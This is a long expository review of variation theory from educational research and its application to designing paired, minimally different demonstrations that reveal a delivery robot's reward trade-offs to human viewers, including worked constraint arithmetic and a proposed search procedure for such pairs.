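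| Class | Teacher knew variation theory | Students who compared the two changes after the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 31 of 38 (82%) |
| 2 | yes | 38 of 39 (97%) |
| 3 | no | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| 4 | no | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| 5 | no | 2 of 33 (6%) |

Overall, 89.6% of the students whose teachers knew the theory reached the target, against 28.3% of the others. The gap is very large, but the study is weak evidence for the theory. Marton and Pang chose the first two teachers partly for their experience with it, so those teachers may have differed in other ways. With only five classes, one teacher's good or bad week could shift a whole group's result, and misbehaving students disrupted the lessons in class 5. The plans also differed in at least four respects, so, as with the steep, smooth ramp, the study can't show whether the constant product, the combined diagram or another difference produced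 the gap.

The teacher of class 3 followed much the same plan as the teachers of classes 4 and 5, but he also drew an unplanned diagram that showed all three possible outcomes together. Marton and Pang think this let students see the relative size of the changes vary. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the scores.

The study's evidence on whether to vary one aspect at a time or several at once is weaker than it appears. Both groups of teachers varied supply and demand separately before varying them together, so this sequence cannot explain why one group did better.

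### Tests with a fixed pattern

The theory is hard to test in classrooms because teachers respond to their students. Angelika Kullberg asked teachers to follow set patterns of variation, but students sometimes raised a contrast that their lesson was supposed to leave out. Marton and Pang concluded that a proper test should build the pattern into the teaching material.

They describe two such experiments on Cantonese, in which the pitch, or tone, of a word helps determine its meaning. Speakers of languages like English find it hard to treat tone as part of a word. In the first experiment, from 2003, Ki and Marton used nine words that combined three tones with three strings of sounds. Some learners studied groups of three words with the same sounds and different tones, while others studied groups with the same tone and different sounds. Learners got better at telling words apart by tone when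 the tones varied within a group.

The second experiment, by Ki, Ahlberg and Marton in 2006, compares single with multiple variation more directly than any of the economics studies. Some learners heard tone and sounds vary one at a time and then together, while others heard both vary from the start. The first group learned better. Both experiments appeared in conference papers, and Marton and Pang give no scores for either in their summary, so it is hard to say how much the order mattered.

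Marton and Pang's 2013 experiment tested whether the background has to stay constant. The idea came from an earlier classroom project in which five classes of 10-year-olds held auctions to learn how supply and demand set prices. The share of pupils who mentioned both supply and demand rose from 10% to 62% in one class, but reached only between 9% and 23% in the other four. The researchers later noticed that only the class that reached 62% had kept the auctioned item the same throughout.

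To test this explanation, Marton and Pang made two versions of a computer auction game and randomly assigned 78 fourth-grade pupils from one school to play one or the other. The versions differed only in what was for sale. In both, cutting a player's money reduced demand, and cutting the number of items reduced supply.

| Round | Money per player | Items for sale | Same-goods version | Different-goods version |
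|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HK$400 | 9 | boxes of candy | assorted snacks |
| 2 | HK$200 | 9 | boxes of candy | assorted soft drinks |
| 3 | HK$200 | 7 | boxes of candy | assorted balls |
| 4 | HK$400 | 6 | boxes of candy | assorted decorations |

Before and after the game, the pupils said how they would set the price of a snack in the school shop. The number who showed the intended understanding, by considering both supply and demand, rose from 5 to 16 out of 40 (40.0%) in the same-goods group and from 5 to 6 out of 38 (15.8%) in the different-goods group. The final gap was about 24 percentage points, but with so few pupils, a standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 5 to 43 points.

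This is better evidence than the 2006 study because the researchers randomly assigned pupils to the versions they played and predicted the result. It suggests that changing something irrelevant can make people less likely to notice what matters, even when they could in principle ignore the change. All the pupils also heard a five-minute summary that explicitly stated the principle, but a difference between the groups remained.

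However, the items in the different-goods version varied within each round as well as between rounds, so the result can't show whether pupils struggled because drinks had replaced snacks or because nine different snacks were on the screen at once. Both versions also changed supply and demand separately before changing them together, so the experiment supports keeping the background constant but doesn't test whether the important aspects should vary one at a time.

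### Altitudes, separately or all at once

Guo and Pang tested this with pupils in Beijing, who studied a printed packet on altitudes for 40 minutes. One packet varied the six critical aspects separately and then together. A second left out the three non-examples, such as the segment that starts partway along a side, so pupils could not compare the three aspects in the definition separately. It still varied the other three aspects separately before varying all six. The third went straight to examples that varied several aspects at once, which Guo and Pang say is how teachers normally present the topic. All three packets included the definition and the same practice exercises and answers.

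The first experiment involved 92 fourth-grade pupils who had not studied altitudes. The second involved 90 fourth-grade pupils at a different school and 94 sixth-grade pupils who had partly learned the concept. Guo and Pang assigned the packets at random in both experiments. The table shows the pupils' average scores afterwards, out of 51.

| Packet | Experiment 1, fourth grade | Experiment 2, fourth grade | Experiment 2, sixth grade |
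|---|---|---|---|
| All six aspects separately, then together | 40.9 | 31.6 | 43.7 |
| Three aspects separately, then all six together | 37.6 | 29.2 | 43.2 |
| Aspects varied together from the start | 35.5 | 24.8 | 42.9 |

In two experiments at different schools, fourth-grade pupils learned significantly more when the six aspects varied separately first than when they all varied together from the start. In the first experiment, the difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation after adjusting for earlier scores, a substantial benefit for 40 minutes of reading.

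Part of the effect may come from seeing more examples. Varying an aspect separately takes extra drawings, and the packets did not contain equal numbers of them. Guo and Pang knew this but decided against adding drawings to the shorter packets. In a pilot study, they had replaced the non-examples with altitudes at new angles, which gave pupils extra practice with direction. Their reason is sound, but it means the effect of the number of examples can't be separated from the effect of the pattern of variation.

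The first two packets provide the comparison closest to a minimal pair. They differed only in the three non-examples, each of which was paired with a true altitude and differed from it in one defining aspect. In the first experiment, pupils who saw these pairs scored about three points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 31 pupils in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It therefore remains uncertain how much the one-difference pairs contributed to the clear result for the whole sequence of separate variation.

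Which packet the sixth-grade pupils received made almost no difference. Guo and Pang had predicted this, because those pupils already knew some of the aspects that the first packet isolated. The pupils' averages of about 43 out of 51 also left less room for one packet to produce higher scores than the other.

### Reasons to let several things vary

The sixth-grade result is evidence against a universal rule that examples should differ in only one respect. A learner who already notices the relevant features may gain nothing from seeing them vary one at a time, and the extra examples take time.

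Someone who sees only closely matched examples may also mistake a feature the examples happen to share for part of the idea. If every altitude in a lesson is vertical, a pupil has good reason to think that all altitudes are vertical. Raviv, Lupyan and Green reviewed research on variability in several fields in 2022 and concluded that more varied examples tend to make early learning harder but improve generalization later. A test given straight after a lesson could therefore favour uniform examples even if varied ones would prepare people better for new cases. The economics game and the altitude packets both ended with such a test.

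The experiment with the stories about the general and the firefighters is also awkward for variation theory, because reading both stories helped people solve the tumour problem even though such different stories are much closer to what Marton and Pang call induction. One possible reply is that adults already know what it means to divide a force, so they only had to learn from the stories that the idea was useful here. That fits Marton and Pang's view that induction can work for ideas people already have. On this account, learners sometimes need cases that are unlike each other.

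Research on prior knowledge does not settle how similar examples should be, and Guo and Pang describe many conflicting findings. Some researchers found that learners with little prior knowledge hardly benefit from comparing unfamiliar examples. Quilici and Mayer found that less able students benefited only when the examples were very different, while Renkl and colleagues found that prior knowledge did not change the effect of variety. These studies used different subjects and different kinds of variety, so one level of similarity is unlikely to suit them all.

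Which feature varies may matter more than how many features vary. *Compared to what?* reports that students learning to solve equations gained most in understanding and flexibility from comparing solution methods, and less from comparing problem types. Rittle-Johnson and Star concluded that comparison helps more when the examples differ in relevant features. Their conclusion agrees with variation theory's advice to vary what the learner should notice, but it does not require everything else to be identical.

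Prior instruction also matters. *Toward instructional design principles* (2016), by Kuo and Wieman, examines contrasting cases for teaching Faraday's law, which relates the voltage in a circuit to a change in magnetic flux. Students benefited more from the cases, and enjoyed them more, if they had not first attended a lecture on the law. This result agrees with the density experiments, although Kuo and Wieman did not set out to find the best number of differences.

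Variation theory can accommodate much of this because it prescribes an order for the examples. Contrast introduces an aspect, and fusion then varies it along with others, so the examples should become more varied over time. Showing a pupil only one matched pair of triangles does not follow the theory. Guo and Pang also explain the sixth-grade result by arguing that an aspect a learner already notices is no longer critical for that learner, so the teacher need not isolate it again.

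These replies make practical sense, and they mean that what to vary depends on what the learners already notice, rather than on a fixed rule. A teacher therefore has to find out what they notice. Marton and his colleagues do this by asking learners to explain something before the lesson and looking for what their answers leave out. In the 2006 study, for instance, about half the students explained the puzzling prices by demand alone.

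### A claim about necessary conditions

Marton and Pang claim that certain patterns of variation are necessary for learning, not just helpful. Taken literally, this means that nobody should learn without the right pattern. In their ideal test, everyone in one group would learn and nobody in the other would. "Obviously, this is not what happened," they write of their own experiment. In 2006, too, 26 of the 92 students in the comparison classes reached the target, although their lesson plan lacked some of the supposedly necessary variation.

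Marton and Pang answer that the condition applies to what a learner experiences, while a researcher can control only what the lesson contains. A student may remember a contrast from somewhere else, imagine one, or ignore an irrelevant change that distracts everybody else. Another student may sit through a well-designed contrast without noticing it. Marton and Pang therefore expect a good pattern of variation to raise the proportion of students who learn, but not to guarantee that any particular student will.

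The answer is reasonable, but it makes the claim that variation is necessary almost impossible to disprove. If someone learns without visible variation, a defender can say that the person must have drawn on earlier experience. The defender can also explain a failure to learn from the right pattern by saying that the learner did not experience it. Test scores can't rule out either explanation, because both depend on what the learner experienced, which nobody measured.

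The number of supporting studies does not help much with this problem. Marton and Pang estimated in 2013 that teachers had carried out nearly 1,000 *learning studies*, in which a group plans a lesson using the theory, watches one member teach it and then revises it. In nearly all the published ones, students did better after the lesson than before. But students usually improve after a lesson, and a project that uses the theory in every lesson has no lessons without it for comparison. Marton and Pang agree that learning studies are a poor way to test their idea, though a good way to improve teaching.

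Experiments can contradict the weaker claim, that more people will notice an aspect if it first varies alone against a constant background, but these two supported it. The fourth-grade pupils in Beijing did worse with the packet that varied everything from the start, and the children bidding for assorted snacks learned less than those bidding for candy. Both experiments were small, and both tested schoolchildren on new material within minutes of the lesson.

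## Choosing what differs between the two demonstrations

The delivery robot's route depends on the scene in front of it and on its weights. A designer who wants the two demonstrations to differ in only one way can change either the scene or the weights and keep the other the same.

In a *two-situation pair*, the robot stays the same, and changing one detail of the scene changes what it does. The earlier example is one such pair, because a longer wall makes the robot drive through the mud instead of going round.

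A *chosen-and-rejected pair* shows the viewer two paths across the same scene: the one the robot takes and the one it would take if a single weight were different. In the mud example, the robot takes the eight dry steps around the mud, but it would drive the six steps straight through if the penalty for a patch of mud were 1 point instead of 3.

Which pair to use depends on the onlooker's question. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) distinguishes "why P rather than Q?", where Q could have happened in the same situation but didn't, from "why P here but Q there?", where both happened, in different situations. A chosen-and-rejected pair suits an onlooker who expected the robot to drive straight on and wants to know why it went round instead. A two-situation pair suits someone who saw it go round on one site and drive through on another.

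A good answer to either question gives only what differs. In one of Miller's examples, a program labels a picture as a bee rather than a fly because the insect has four wings instead of two. Its six legs don't help explain that choice, since flies have six legs too. In the two-situation pair, the difference is a visible square of wall, but in the chosen-and-rejected pair nothing in the scene differs, so the explanation lies in the robot's weights, which the viewer can't see.

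### Where the robot switches

The *switch point* is the value of a detail in the scene at which the robot changes its choice. For a single patch of mud, it is a detour of three extra steps, where both routes score the same. The two-situation pair shows that the switch point lies between two and four extra steps. Both demonstrations show real behaviour, so a viewer who later remembers only one still remembers something true about the robot.

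Researchers have tried similar displays with game-playing programs. In the user study for *RACCER* (2023), participants saw a game state and the program's action, and then altered states in which the program would act differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports that altered states of this kind helped people understand the strategies of different programs but did not help them choose the right program for a task. Participants also found the altered states unsatisfying, possibly because of image quality. Knowing which changes would make a program act differently may not be enough to judge whether its priorities suit a task.

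### What the robot gave up

Showing the robot's chosen route alongside the straight route it rejected tells the viewer that the robot took two extra steps to stay out of the mud. This helps most when the viewer would otherwise imagine the wrong alternative, and adds little if they have already thought of the straight route. In either case, the pair doesn't show how many more steps the robot would take to avoid mud.

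Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, tested a display of this kind with a simulated indoor robot that balances travel time, collisions and driving through people's private areas. The robot presents its route along with one to three alternatives, each better on one goal. For each alternative, it uses the form "I could ... However ..." to explain what that route would gain and lose, and that the gain is not worth the loss. For instance, the robot might reject a route that is five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions is 0.4 higher.

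The 99 participants each received a set of priorities, expressed as prices, and judged whether the robot's route was the best one for those priorities. Everyone saw the route and its totals, and about half also saw the alternatives with their explanations. The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher in that half (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The benefit matters most when the robot's priorities differ from the person's. In those cases, a typical participant's chance of judging correctly, as estimated by the fitted model, is about 44% without the explanations and about 75% with them.

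This is good evidence for showing people the rejected option when they have to judge a robot's priorities. But the alternatives came with numbers and sentences, so the experiment can't show how well two paths would work without them. Participants also didn't have to work out the robot's weights or predict its route in a new building.

The designer must label the rejected path as one the robot does not take. Otherwise, a viewer could conclude that the robot chooses at random and sometimes drives through the mud in this scene. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) shows the alternative as a red rectangle that starts around the real agent and moves away as their paths diverge. Colour only distinguishes the paths, whereas a caption such as "The robot would go this way if it minded mud a third as much" also explains them.

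The rejected path also has to make sense. Lee and colleagues criticize the standard way of generating counterfactuals, which changes one of the robot's actions and then has the robot follow its best route from there. The resulting path can avoid mud early on and cross it later, which no set of weights in the delivery task would produce. They instead use the best path under weights a viewer might plausibly believe.

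*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) deals with a related problem, that two agents may act differently because one is less capable. Its method keeps only disagreements where both agents rate the situation about equally and do about equally well afterwards by their own standards. For the same reason, the delivery robot's rejected path shouldn't include a collision with the wall, because the comparison would then show the viewer that the robot can steer rather than how it weighs mud against steps.

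### Which pair counts as contrast

Booth and colleagues apply variation theory to a robot's *policy*, the rule that determines its action in every situation. They define contrast as showing different policies in one environment, and generalization as showing one policy in different environments. By these definitions, a chosen-and-rejected pair is a contrast because its two paths come from different weights in the same scene, while a two-situation pair is part of a generalization.

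The labels change if the object of learning changes. Suppose a construction worker needs to know how long a detour the robot will accept. The object of learning is now the switch point, and the aspect in focus is the length of the detour. The two-situation pair is a contrast because it varies that length and keeps the rest of the scene constant. To generalize, the designer would keep the detour at two extra steps and vary the position of the mud, the direction of travel and the length of the whole journey. The robot would go round the mud every time.

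Booth and colleagues' own review contains both uses. They describe several methods for summarizing a policy as contrast because the methods vary the robot's state, which is the aspect in focus, under a fixed policy. For methods that teach people a robot's objective, they describe varied environments under a fixed policy as generalization. These descriptions are compatible, but they show that classifying a pair requires knowing what it is supposed to teach.

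This affects which pair a designer shows first, because variation theory puts contrast before generalization. A designer teaching the policy would begin with the chosen-and-rejected pair, while one teaching the switch point would begin with the two-situation pair.

### What earlier robot studies did

Booth and colleagues reviewed 35 mostly influential papers in which people learn about robots or teach them through feedback, preferences and corrections. They compared the papers with a sequence of repetition (seeing the robot act again in the same environment), contrast, generalization and fusion. None followed the whole sequence, although each used some principle found in theories of human learning without drawing on the theories themselves.

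In one of the reviewed studies, Dragan and Srinivasa showed people how a robot moved towards various goals under a single policy. This improved people's predictions of its movements, but less than the researchers had expected. Participants compared movements from different policies only in the test, where they picked one of three. Booth and colleagues suggest that people might have learned more if they had seen those contrasts before the test. In another study, Sequeira and Gervasio found that the right amount of variety was hard to choose when everything varied together. Too much variety confused people about what the robot could do, and too little led them to overestimate or underestimate its abilities.

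Bajcsy and colleagues came closer to testing single changes. People corrected a robot's movement by hand, and the robot updated either every feature the correction had affected or only the one that had changed most. Updating one feature at a time worked better. This comparison concerned what the robot learned from the person, while a paired demonstration has to teach the person about the robot. Booth and colleagues expect people to benefit from single changes too.

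The review therefore identifies an untested idea, with no evidence that the full sequence works or fails with robots. Booth and colleagues also acknowledge that variation theory doesn't include instructions for applying it to robots. Some aspects to vary can be identified from the task, but the researchers think choosing how to group and present them will take substantial experimentation and prototyping.

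*How to Understand Your Robot*, a shorter companion paper by Booth, Sharma and colleagues, lists many possible objects of learning, including the robot's policy, its environments, its starting states and the features it uses. It warns that a designer usually can't guarantee that the aspect in focus is a critical one. For example, a pair that varies the length of the detour will teach little to someone who hasn't realized that the brown squares are mud.

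### Four meanings of "minimal"

Two demonstrations can be alike in several ways, and a pair that is minimal in one way may not be minimal in another:

- **Weights:** the robots behind the two paths have almost the same weights, or weights that differ for only one feature.
- **Feature totals:** the paths have similar counts, such as eight steps and no mud against six steps and one patch.
- **Scene:** the layouts match except for one detail, such as a square of wall.
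- **Visible motion:** the robot covers nearly the same ground in both demonstrations.

A small change in weight can change the robot's route. In the original scene, going round the mud scores −8 whatever the mud weight. With a mud weight of −2.1, driving through scores −8.1, so the robot goes round. With a weight of −1.9, driving through scores −7.9, so it drives through. A much larger change, from −3 to −10, does not affect the route.

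*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a general explanation for such jumps. When two actions are almost tied, a small change in the reward function can change which one is best while barely changing the best achievable score. In the example, the robot changes its whole route even though the best score moves only from −8 to −7.9. Xu writes about language models, but the result applies to a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions that also covers robots like this one.

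Xu also proves that adding some randomness to an agent's choices removes the jump. Under the earlier rule for imperfect agents, the robot would go round about 52% of the time with a mud weight of −2.1 and about 48% of the time with −1.9. A designer whose robot behaves like this should avoid near-ties, because either demonstration could easily show the wrong route.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, found a similar mismatch in a driving simulation. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights and compared each with the weights of a simulated user. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the extra costs of the resulting paths fell into a few distinct groups, because many different weights produced nearly the same driving. So closeness in weights is a poor guide to how similar two demonstrations will look.

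Two routes can also have the same feature totals but look different. Suppose the mud lies halfway along a straight six-step route with open ground beside it. The robot can leave the line just before the mud and rejoin it just after, or it can move over to the next row at the start and stay there until the end. Both detours take eight dry steps and score −8, so they tie under the robot's weights. But the short swerve covers every square of the straight route except the muddy one, while the other detour shares only the start and the destination.

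*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) measures this kind of closeness with the *modified Hausdorff distance*, which averages the distance from each point on one path to the nearest point on the other, repeats this in the other direction, and keeps the larger average. If only the robot's position is counted, the short swerve is about 0.33 squares from the straight route and the other detour about 0.78. The full measure also includes factors such as the positions of people in the scene. The researchers weighted the factors by trying different values until the results matched their own sense of similarity.

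A difference can also be too small to teach anything. On a large site, the robot might take a route with 41 steps and five patches of mud instead of one with 39 steps and six patches. It still takes two extra steps to avoid one patch, as in the original scene, but a viewer would have to count carefully to notice. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that alternatives with very similar totals may not help people understand a trade-off, and their method can aim for a minimum improvement in the goal it is illustrating. Booth and colleagues cite a finding that people could not say which behaviour they preferred when the differences were imperceptible or the options were about equally good. A "minimal" contrast should therefore limit how many things differ without making the remaining difference as small as possible.

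### Matching the pair to the purpose

No pair can be as similar as possible in all four ways, so the designer must choose which similarity the lesson needs. The table gives a rule for each purpose. These rules follow from what each kind of pair shows, but researchers have not yet compared them in an experiment.

| What the viewer needs | What to show | What to hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| To predict when the robot will change its route | A two-situation pair with one scene on each side of the switch point | The robot, and every detail of the scene except one |
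| To understand a surprising route | A chosen-and-rejected pair whose rejected path is the one the viewer expected | The scene, every weight except one, and the totals of features outside the trade-off |
| To judge whether the robot's priorities suit a job | A chosen-and-rejected pair whose rejected path is the best one for the person's own priorities | The scene, and every weight except the one in dispute |
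| To learn that a detail makes no difference | Two scenes that differ in that detail, with the same route in both | The robot, and the rest of the scene |
| To see what a software update changed | The old and new versions' paths, each with a version label | The scene |

The hospital manager, who would accept ten extra steps to keep mud off the wards, has to judge the robot's priorities. A useful scene has one patch of mud and a way round that adds six steps. The robot drives through the mud because that scores −9, while going round scores −12. The rejected path goes round, as a robot with the manager's priorities would. The manager can see at once that the robot's priorities are wrong for the hospital, but also needs the two-situation pair to find out how far wrong they are.

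The last two rows of the table need different labels from an ordinary chosen-and-rejected pair, because both demonstrations show what a robot actually does. Miller notes that people may reasonably ask why two different situations led to the same outcome, or why an updated program gives a different answer to the same problem. To find scenes for an update pair, the designer can use Amitai and Amir's method for comparing robots, from *I Don't Think So* (2021).

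When similarity in visible motion conflicts with the other kinds of similarity, the designer can usually give it up. In a two-situation pair, a large change of route probably helps, because the viewer has to notice that the robot switched. In a chosen-and-rejected pair, paths that overlap until they reach the mud are likely to draw attention to the point where they diverge. If several routes score equally well, as the two eight-step detours do, the designer can choose the short swerve without misrepresenting the robot's weights.

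## Constructing a pair that isolates one trade-off

After deciding which kind of pair to show, a designer has to build scenes in which the robot's choice depends on one trade-off. Even a scene that looks suitable can leave the viewer with almost no information about the value of that trade-off, or lead them to infer a wrong value. The designer can find these problems with simple algebra before anyone watches the demonstrations.

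### The constraint behind a choice

A robot takes path A instead of path B when A scores at least as high. Since each score is a weighted sum of features, the choice means that

w · (features of A − features of B) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each weight by the difference in its feature and adding the results. Inverse reinforcement learning has used constraints of this form since Ng and Russell's paper.

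In the original mud scene, A is the way round, with eight steps and no mud, and B is the straight route, with six steps and one patch. So A has one patch fewer and two steps more. If a step has a weight of −1 and a patch of mud has a weight of −c, then c is the trade-off in steps per patch, and the constraint becomes

(−c × −1) + (−1 × 2) ≥ 0, or c ≥ 2

If the robot had driven through the mud instead, the same calculation would give c ≤ 2.

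Each constraint compares two paths the robot could have taken in the same scene. A two-situation pair therefore gives two constraints, one from each scene, and the viewer has to imagine the alternative path in both. Subtracting the features of one demonstration from those of the other would be a mistake, because the robot never had to choose between them. A chosen-and-rejected pair gives only one constraint, but the viewer can see both paths.

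### Two features that pull in opposite directions

If two routes differ in only one feature, the robot's choice shows whether that feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters. Suppose both routes take eight steps, but one crosses a patch of mud and the robot takes the dry one. The step counts cancel, so the choice shows only that the mud penalty c ≥ 0. A penalty of 0.1 steps and a penalty of 100 would both explain it. Likewise, if only the number of steps differs, the viewer learns only that the robot prefers short routes.

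Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, show how the starting point affects what a demonstration reveals. Their example is an agent that prefers shaded roads and can reach its target by more than one route. From one starting point, it takes the shaded road, which makes its preference clear. From another, its choice shows only a preference about road length, and from a third, its choice shows nothing about its preferences.

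A pair can also fail when two features differ. If the robot takes a route that is both shorter and drier than the alternative, any robot that tries to avoid mud and extra steps would do the same. The choice reveals a trade-off only if each route is better than the other in one of the two features, so that the robot must either take more steps to avoid mud or cross mud to save steps.

The two features can be a reward and a penalty, and neither has to be the number of steps. In the full version of the delivery task, recharging the battery earns 3.5 points. Suppose each scene has two equally long routes, so steps don't affect the choice. One route crosses mud to reach a charging station, and the other has no mud and no station. If there is one patch of mud, the robot takes the muddy route, because it gains 3.5 points and loses 3. If there are two patches, it would lose 6 points, so it takes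 the other route. The pair shows that a recharge is worth at least one patch of mud and at most two.

A pair about one trade-off should differ in exactly two features, with one demonstration better on the first and the other better on the second. If a third feature also differs, its weight enters the constraint, and the viewer can no longer calculate a limit on the trade-off from the two features alone.

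### Narrowing the limits on mud

If the delivery robot takes d extra steps to avoid n patches of mud, then c is at least d/n. If it drives through them instead, c is at most d/n.

The earlier two-situation pair, with one patch of mud and detours of two and four steps, gives 2 ≤ c ≤ 4. A detour of three steps would narrow this range, but it is impossible on this grid because the robot moves only up, down, left or right. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every step takes the robot to a square of the other colour. All routes between the same two squares therefore have an even number of steps, or all have an odd number, so their lengths can't differ by an odd number. This would not hold for a robot that could also move diagonally in one step.

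The designer can narrow the limits on c by adding mud to the straight route. Suppose that route crosses three patches, for which the robot loses 9 points. The robot takes a detour of eight steps but not one of ten, so c lies between 8/3 and 10/3, or about 2.67 and 3.33. The table shows the closest usable detours for different amounts of mud.

| Patches on the straight route | Longest detour accepted | Shortest detour refused | Limits on c |
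|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 2.67 to 3.33 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| 5 | 14 | 16 | 2.8 to 3.2 |

Adding mud patches doesn't always narrow the limits. Two patches lose the robot 6 points, the same as a six-step detour, so it could take either route. The designer then has to use detours of four and eight steps, which give the same limits as a single patch. Four patches give wider limits than three for the same reason. The designer knows the robot's weights and can easily check for such ties in advance.

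If viewers knew that the robot rated six extra steps and two patches of mud equally, they could calculate from this tie that c is 3. But the robot takes only one route on each run, and a viewer who saw both routes on different runs might think it was choosing at random. The designer would have to state that the routes are equal, and the viewer would then learn the trade-off from the caption instead of from the robot's behaviour.

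Adding mud can make the demonstration less informative if the robot can cross some patches and avoid others. Suppose a gap in the wall lets it cross one of the three patches and avoid the other two with a two-step detour. This route loses 5 points compared with a dry, direct route, while driving through all the mud loses 9 and the full eight-step detour loses 8. The robot takes the partial detour, which shows only that c is between 1 and 6. To prevent this, the designer can put the patches in a walled corridor with no exits between them. The designer needs to compare the intended path with every other available path, not just the intended alternative, because a third path may lose fewer points than either.

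If the robot sometimes makes mistakes, the designer also has to consider how close the scores are. In the one-patch and three-patch pairs, the better route wins by one point in each scene, so under the rule used earlier for imperfect agents, the robot would take it only about 73% of the time. In the four-patch pair, the margin is two points and the robot would take the better route about 88% of the time. Slightly wider limits may be worth accepting for such a robot.

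### When a third feature differs

On a grid, the designer can often match the other features exactly because their values are whole numbers. A robot arm moves continuously, and changing its path usually changes several features at once.

Suppose an arm carries a mug past someone sitting at a bench. Its reward function penalizes the time it takes, its closeness to the person and its height above the bench. Closeness here is a score that increases as the arm gets nearer to the person. The arm chooses a path that takes 1.5 seconds longer than the alternative and has 0.4 units less closeness. If c is the number of seconds the robot would spend to avoid one unit of closeness, then

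0.4c − 1.5 ≥ 0, or c ≥ 3.75

Now suppose the chosen path is also lower, saving 0.2 units of height, and that each unit of height is as bad to the robot as h seconds. Part of the benefit of the slower path comes from the lower height, so the constraint is

0.4c + 0.2h − 1.5 ≥ 0, or c ≥ 3.75 − 0.5h

If h is 3, the choice shows only that c is at least 2.25. A robot with a c of 2.5 would choose the slower path, but a viewer who overlooked the height would conclude that its c was at least 3.75. The pair was supposed to isolate the trade-off between time and closeness, but height also affects the choice. If h were 7.5 or more, the lower height would justify the extra time by itself, and the choice would give no evidence that closeness affects the robot's choices.

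The effect depends on which path the extra difference favours. If the chosen path were 0.2 units *higher*, the constraint would be c ≥ 3.75 + 0.5h, or 5.25 when h is 3. A viewer who ignored height would still conclude that c is at least 3.75, which is true but weaker than it could be. The same reasoning applies when the robot refuses the slower path and the pair gives an upper limit. So if a designer can't remove an unwanted difference, it should count against the path the robot takes.

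The designer also needs a *tolerance*, the largest acceptable unwanted difference. A difference of 0.02 units of height would lower the limit by only 0.15 when h is 3. But viewers don't know h, and if one guessed that it was 10, the limit they inferred would be lower by 0.5. It is therefore safer to base the tolerance on the largest weight that viewers might plausibly assume. Making the intended difference larger also reduces the effect of an unwanted one. If the slower path took 3 seconds longer and had 0.8 units less closeness, the limit without a leak would still be 3.75, but saving 0.2 units of height would lower it by only half as much as before.

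Some pairs may be hard to find among an arm's existing movements. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes an arm that carries a knife in a kitchen with a cat and a stove. The researchers generated a set of paths in simulation, and the robot could ask people to choose between them. The paths varied widely in where the knife pointed, so there were many comparisons about its direction. Fewer paths stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so comparisons about balancing distance from one against distance from the other were rarer. A designer who needs such a comparison may have to move the objects and plan new paths.

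### Searching for a pair

Published methods do parts of this search, but none of those described here does all of it. The following procedure is a proposal that still needs testing.

1. Choose the two features and use the robot's weights to calculate where it should switch.
2. Start with several layouts and generate scenes from each one by varying a single detail, such as the length of a wall. In each scene, plan the robot's best path and an alternative, which is the best path for a robot that gives one of the two features a different weight.
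3. Reject the scene if the two paths are the same, if their scores are tied or too close for the robot to choose reliably, or if any other feature differs by more than the tolerance.
4. Reject the scene if a viewer could not easily see how the paths differ in the two chosen features.
5. For a two-situation pair, match scenes from the same layout that lie on opposite sides of the switch point, and prefer the match with the narrowest limits. For a chosen-and-rejected pair, keep the single scene with the tightest limit on the side that matters to the viewer.

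The table applies these steps to the delivery robot. Each row compares going round with driving straight through.

| Patches avoided | Extra steps | Recharges gained | Route taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | straight | Reject: only steps differ |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | round | Keep: c ≥ 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | straight | Keep: c ≤ 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | round | Reject: recharging also differs |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | either | Reject: tie |
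| 3 | 8 | 0 | round | Keep: c ≥ 2.67 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | straight | Keep: c ≤ 3.33 |

The scene with the charging station shows why the procedure rejects unwanted differences before it looks for narrow limits. A viewer who missed the station would conclude that c is at least 4, the highest lower limit in the table, although the true value is 3. Subtracting the 3.5 points from recharging reduces that lower limit to 0.5.

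The check for visible differences also has to come before the preference for narrow limits on c, or the search would favour very large scenes. For example, with 21 patches of mud, the robot would accept 62 extra steps and refuse 64, which puts c between about 2.95 and 3.05, but few viewers would count that far. A designer can limit the number of objects in a scene, or accept the one-patch pair if viewers only need to predict what the robot will do at single patches.

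On a small grid, a program can try every scene. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) reports 25,600 possible demonstrations in one version of the delivery task. For a robot arm, the program would have to sample object positions or use an optimization method to find promising positions.

### Similar searches for robots that learn

Recent work on generating contrasting paths often has the opposite aim of helping a robot learn what a person wants. The robot shows two paths, the person says which is better, and the robot updates its estimate of the person's weights. The same inequality applies, with the person's weights in place of the robot's.

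*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents the method closest to the procedure above. The method draws possible weights from the robot's current beliefs, keeps a diverse selection and plans the best path for each. It then compares every pair of paths and chooses the pair for which the person's answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty most. An outer search repeats this in different scenes. In a street-delivery task, for example, it changes the surfaces along the shortest route, much as a designer might add or remove mud.

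Tung and colleagues tested the method with 25 people, who compared paths in a tabletop task and a delivery task. One alternative method used randomly generated paths in randomly chosen scenes. People rated how easy it was to choose between the paths on a seven-point scale, and the median rating was 6.0 for the new method and 4.5 for the random one. In the delivery task, the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.78 for the new method and 0.57 for the random one. This is some evidence that people find it easier to compare paths that each make sense for some set of weights, although the methods also chose their scenes differently. The study doesn't show that such pairs teach people a robot's weights. The method also doesn't limit how many features differ, so its most informative pair could mix several trade-offs.

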